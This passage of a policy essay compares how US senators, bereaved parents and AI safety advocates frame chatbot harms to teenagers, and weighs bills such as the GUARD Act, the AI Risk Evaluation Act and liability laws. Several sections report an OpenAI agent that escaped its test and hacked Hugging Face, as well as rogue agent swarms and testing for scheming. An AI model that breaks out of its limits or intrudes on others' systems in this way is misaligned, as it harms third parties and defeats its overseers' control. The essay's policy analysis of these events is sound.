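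Some journalists altogether reject stories about AI escaping human control. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode complains that such stories treat programs as people, repeat chief executives' claims and play down avoidable human failures. His complaint applies to the teen cases, though he is not writing about them. If a reporter writes that ChatGPT went rogue with Adam Raine, readers may not ask who approved GPT-4o's release after what his family alleges was a week of safety testing. Soares also blames the companies, but a short news item can easily omit that half of his argument.

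### The Senate hearing

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the Senate hearing on 16 September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official record, includes his opening statement, in which he said that companies were harming children "for one reason only", profit, and that they "know exactly what is going on". Nobody mentions superintelligence in the hearing transcript, *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

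Megan Garcia testified that companies had the technology to add safeguards and chose not to. Matthew Raine said of the problem, "I don't believe that they can't fix it." He argued that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT shut down conversations about suicide, as it does with some conversations about politics. A third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, began to blame the chatbot for harming her son, then corrected herself and blamed "the people programming it".

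Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said technology companies had told him for 20 years that what he wanted was technologically impossible, and that events kept proving them wrong. He compared chatbots to cars with defective brakes. When he asked whether companies could design and implement safeguards, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media answered, "Yes." Hawley mocked the companies for saying that rewriting an algorithm is hard.

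The people in that room treated the claim that companies cannot control their models as an excuse companies make. Soares thinks the claim is largely true, which frightens him. The families and the AI safety advocates want to hold the same companies to account, but they disagree about premise 1 and about how hard the problem is to fix.

This disagreement could matter in court, because a California jury that weighs the risks and benefits of a product's design can consider whether a safer design was feasible. It would help OpenAI's defence if the company could show that nobody knew how to make a chatbot reliably safe for a suicidal teenager. The Raines can reply that OpenAI could simply have ended the conversation. Soares's view doesn't excuse OpenAI either, because he could argue that a company that can't steer its product shouldn't give it to children.

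Torney came closest to describing a control problem. He told Blumenthal that "the guardrails don't work" and called chatbots' habit of agreeing with users "a fatal flaw". He also said that companies train their models on the entire internet, including suicide forums. Soares could have used all these points, but Torney used them to argue that companies build their products to hook teenagers. Mitch Prinstein, the psychologist, spoke of "a crisis for our species", meaning adolescents replacing friends with chatbots.

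Two statements came closer to the advocates' position. Matthew Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. AI safety advocates demand the same certainty about superintelligence. Hawley concluded that the companies "cannot be trusted with this power", which is close to the weaker claim that premises 1 to 4 support, although he distrusted the companies' motives rather than their skill.

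The choice of speakers helps explain the language used at the hearing. All three parents were suing, and several senators were promoting bills to make suing easier, so they had reason to stress the companies' choices and negligence. Hawley said he had invited Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, but they did not come, so nobody testified that a company had tried hard to prevent the chatbots' harmful replies and failed.

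### How Hawley and Blumenthal connect the two dangers

Hawley and Blumenthal have sponsored bills on both subjects. At the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned the broad AI framework the two had been working on, but said that what the parents described "demands action on its own, as a separate issue".

Thirteen days later, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on request. A developer that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would test for loss of control and "scheming behavior", and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

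Senators Hawley and Blumenthal did not mention children when they announced their AI evaluation bill. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), Hawley talks about national security, civil liberties and jobs. Blumenthal says that companies have "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public".

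Their bill on children, the GUARD Act, followed in October. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companion chatbots to tell all users that they are not human. In *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), Blumenthal blames a "race to the bottom" in which companies put profit ahead of safety. He attributes both dangers to haste and greed. This is close to Tegmark's argument about companies that release products before their rivals do, but Blumenthal does not infer a loss of control from the harm to teenagers.

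Senator Richard Blumenthal connected the bills more directly in April 2026, when the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act. In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved* (Blumenthal's office), he says the bill "directly resulted" from work on AI that he and Hawley began in 2023. He again linked the two by arguing that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, telling the committee, "I'm done with 'trust us.'"

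Other coverage has linked the two bills more loosely. A local television report from KTLA describes a bill to stop chatbots targeting children but calls it the evaluation act, apparently by mistake. When Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* mentioned the bills together, Hawley defended the evaluation act as a "pretty modest" way of tracking national security risks.

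By September 2026 the senators were citing a different example of AI going wrong. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they asked congressional leaders for a vote on the evaluation act and wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. The passages he quotes do not mention teenagers. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley also cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry into the hack, a case where an AI had got past its limits.

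Even then, he described the problem as a faulty product. At a 30 September hearing on rogue AI agents, he said, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Blumenthal had used almost the same words about chatbots a year earlier. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Hawley's version of the rule: "if you break it, you pay for it."

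Three state legislators, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, reasoned more like Miller. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot" and wrote about what would be at risk if researchers couldn't reliably prevent their models from going rogue. Their argument has the same form as Miller's question about the chatbot and the 14-year-old, but it starts from an agent that had escaped its test.

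### Whether child safety opens the way to wider rules

Campaigners disagree about whether laws to protect children will also help against larger dangers. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, thinks they can. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, he compares chatbots to car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling. His organization lobbied for a California bill that originally would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit. Legislators weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying that it might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether.

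Weiss believes that if developers had to look for any harm their products might do, they could also catch models that help people build weapons or that escape human control. He adds that concern for children has made safety part of a conversation that used to be about beating China. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, supports building safety into products from the start, because rules about process can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. She points out that adults are vulnerable to flattery too.

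Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, is glad that politicians care about child safety but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that cover risks to children among others. He and Weiss both want outside checks on AI companies, but they disagree about whether a narrow law is a first step towards a general one or an obstacle to it.

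Engineers can test car seats because they know what a crash is like. Similarly, an auditor could write conversations in which a teenager becomes suicidal and check the model's replies. To test for loss of control, the auditor would need to give the model tools and a long task and watch for attempts to get around its limits. Passing the first test is almost no evidence that a model would pass the second. But the second could use the trained auditors, legal access to models, and habit of publishing failures developed for the first.

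An audit that a company must pass before selling a product can also come too late. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told the senators in September 2026 that developers should have to accept evaluations during development and internal use, Roll Call reports. Children cannot talk to a chatbot before its release, so a law written only to protect them would probably not require these earlier evaluations.

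Events in Congress partly support each side. The GUARD Act won a unanimous committee vote six months after it was introduced, while the evaluation act, introduced a month before it, was still waiting for a vote a year later. This supports Weiss's view that lawmakers act more readily for children, but it doesn't show that the GUARD Act helped the evaluation act. The senators cited hacking when they revived the evaluation act, and Solender attributes the wider burst of activity to warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

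Sympathy for children does not guarantee a law. Blumenthal told the 2025 hearing that the Senate had passed his Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 and that technology companies had then blocked it in the House. The GUARD Act was still awaiting a full Senate vote in June 2026, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF opposes the bill as a ban that would restrict speech and shut parents out of the decision.

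### Campaigners who reject the extinction argument

Some critics of AI companies find a coalition with AI safety advocates unattractive, whatever laws it might win. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that warnings about imminent doom have mainly made AI companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be". On this view, a company gains investors and influence when people believe its product might take over the world. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch likewise argues that talk of existential risk serves the industry. Marcus still wants much more work on AI safety, but based on a realistic view of what today's systems can do.

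This objection is weaker against the teen cases than against most warnings about superintelligence. A chatbot that tells a despairing boy what he wants to hear is a poor advertisement, because it makes the technology look unreliable rather than all-powerful. Bereaved families have also sued Character.AI and OpenAI over their chatbots. But the advocates then ask people to believe that the same companies are on course to build a superintelligence, which brings back the problem Marcus sees.

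Someone who shares Marcus's doubts can still work with Soares on a particular bill. Both could support compulsory testing, the doubter because chatbots are shoddy and Soares because their successors might be lethal. They would find it harder to share a movement whose main demand is a worldwide halt to superintelligence research, since a person who thinks superintelligence is decades away has more urgent demands. A joint campaign that put extinction first might lose the people who know most about present harms.

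### Using the deaths for another cause

Matthew Raine told senators that his family was speaking out to spare other families the same suffering. Megan Garcia hoped her son's story could mean that Congress "stood up for children and families". An advocate who uses either boy's death to argue against superintelligence is pursuing a goal that neither parent mentioned at the hearing. A person could think this is wrong even if the argument were sound, because the death gives emotional force to a cause that the family did not choose.

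One reply is that people routinely learn from deaths. After a plane crash, for example, investigators look for lessons about future aircraft without needing the relatives' permission. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because investigators first establish what happened, and their lessons are usually about similar planes. The facts of the Raine case are still in dispute, and Soares draws a lesson about a machine that doesn't exist.

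Soares could also say that if he is right about the danger, keeping quiet would put every other child at risk. That is a good reason to speak, but it doesn't justify speaking carelessly. If it did, it would excuse even a misleading use of any death, as long as the speaker believed enough was at stake. An advocate who accepts the argument still has to say which claims are only alleged, and to mention that the Raines themselves believe OpenAI could have prevented their son's death.

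Matthew Raine told senators that on the day his son Adam died, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a talk in favour of releasing AI systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "Low stakes for who?" On Altman's reasoning, harm from today's models is partly information about how to handle stronger ones. An advocate who calls Adam's case a seed of something worse is also using it as information about the future, though he did not cause the harm and wants to stop it. Raine's question is reasonable to ask of both men.

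*Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (Axios, 2026) reports that bereaved families are urging Congress to pass the GUARD Act and not to replace it with weaker proposals. A rival bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would instead require family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots. Advocates who cite the deaths can better answer the ethical objection if they also support the families' bill rather than leave the families to lobby alone. They would give up little by supporting it, since a ban on companions for minors would not prevent rules on superintelligence.

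### How the diagnosis changes the remedy

A ban for minors deals with the fault if chatbots are only unsuitable for children, but if developers cannot steer what they build, the remedy has to apply to how models are trained. Senator Bernie Sanders backs a bill of this second kind, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The table compares how far five measures would have applied to Adam Raine's conversations and to the agent that hacked Hugging Face.

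| Measure | Fault it addresses | Adam Raine's conversations | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors | A product unsuitable for children | Only if the law counted ChatGPT as a companion | No |
| Product liability for AI systems | A defective design | Yes, after the harm | Perhaps, after the harm |
| Safety audit before release | Too little testing | Yes, if it included long conversations | No, the agent was still in testing |
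| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Dangers that nobody has measured | Probably not | Perhaps, since it covers developers from the start of training |
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that nobody can control | No | No |

A ban on superintelligence, the measure that best fits Soares's diagnosis, would not have applied to either event because neither system was a superintelligence. An advocate who tells Adam Raine's story and then asks for this ban is therefore proposing a law that would not have protected him. This is not an argument against the ban, which is meant to prevent something that has not happened yet.

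Unlike most remedies, liability can work whether AI companies are unable or unwilling to prevent harm. It would give a company a reason to prevent the harm if it could, or to withdraw the product if it could not. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm they cause. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, went further at the 2026 hearing and recommended strict liability for AI developers. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness, and courts would have less need to decide whether the company was unable or unwilling to prevent the harm.

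The GUARD Act's criminal penalties depend much more on why the harm happened. They apply to a company that "knowingly or recklessly" offers minors a chatbot that encourages suicide or engages in sexually explicit conduct. A prosecutor would have to show something close to what the Raines allege. A company that took reasonable care would probably avoid the penalties if its training still produced an effect that nobody expected, as Soares thinks can happen.

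Liability also stops working when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for. As an invented example, suppose a new system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is at most $500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. If the disaster destroyed the courts and killed everyone who might sue, the developer would pay no damages.

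The senators' shared language of defective products is therefore less helpful for superintelligence than for chatbots. "If you break it, you pay for it" is a sensible rule for a company that has harmed a child or hacked a rival, because someone is still there to collect damages. To prevent an irreversible failure, a government would have to act beforehand, by inspecting systems during training or forbidding some of them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sought a similarly preventive remedy when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Liu reports that the group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and did not ask for money.
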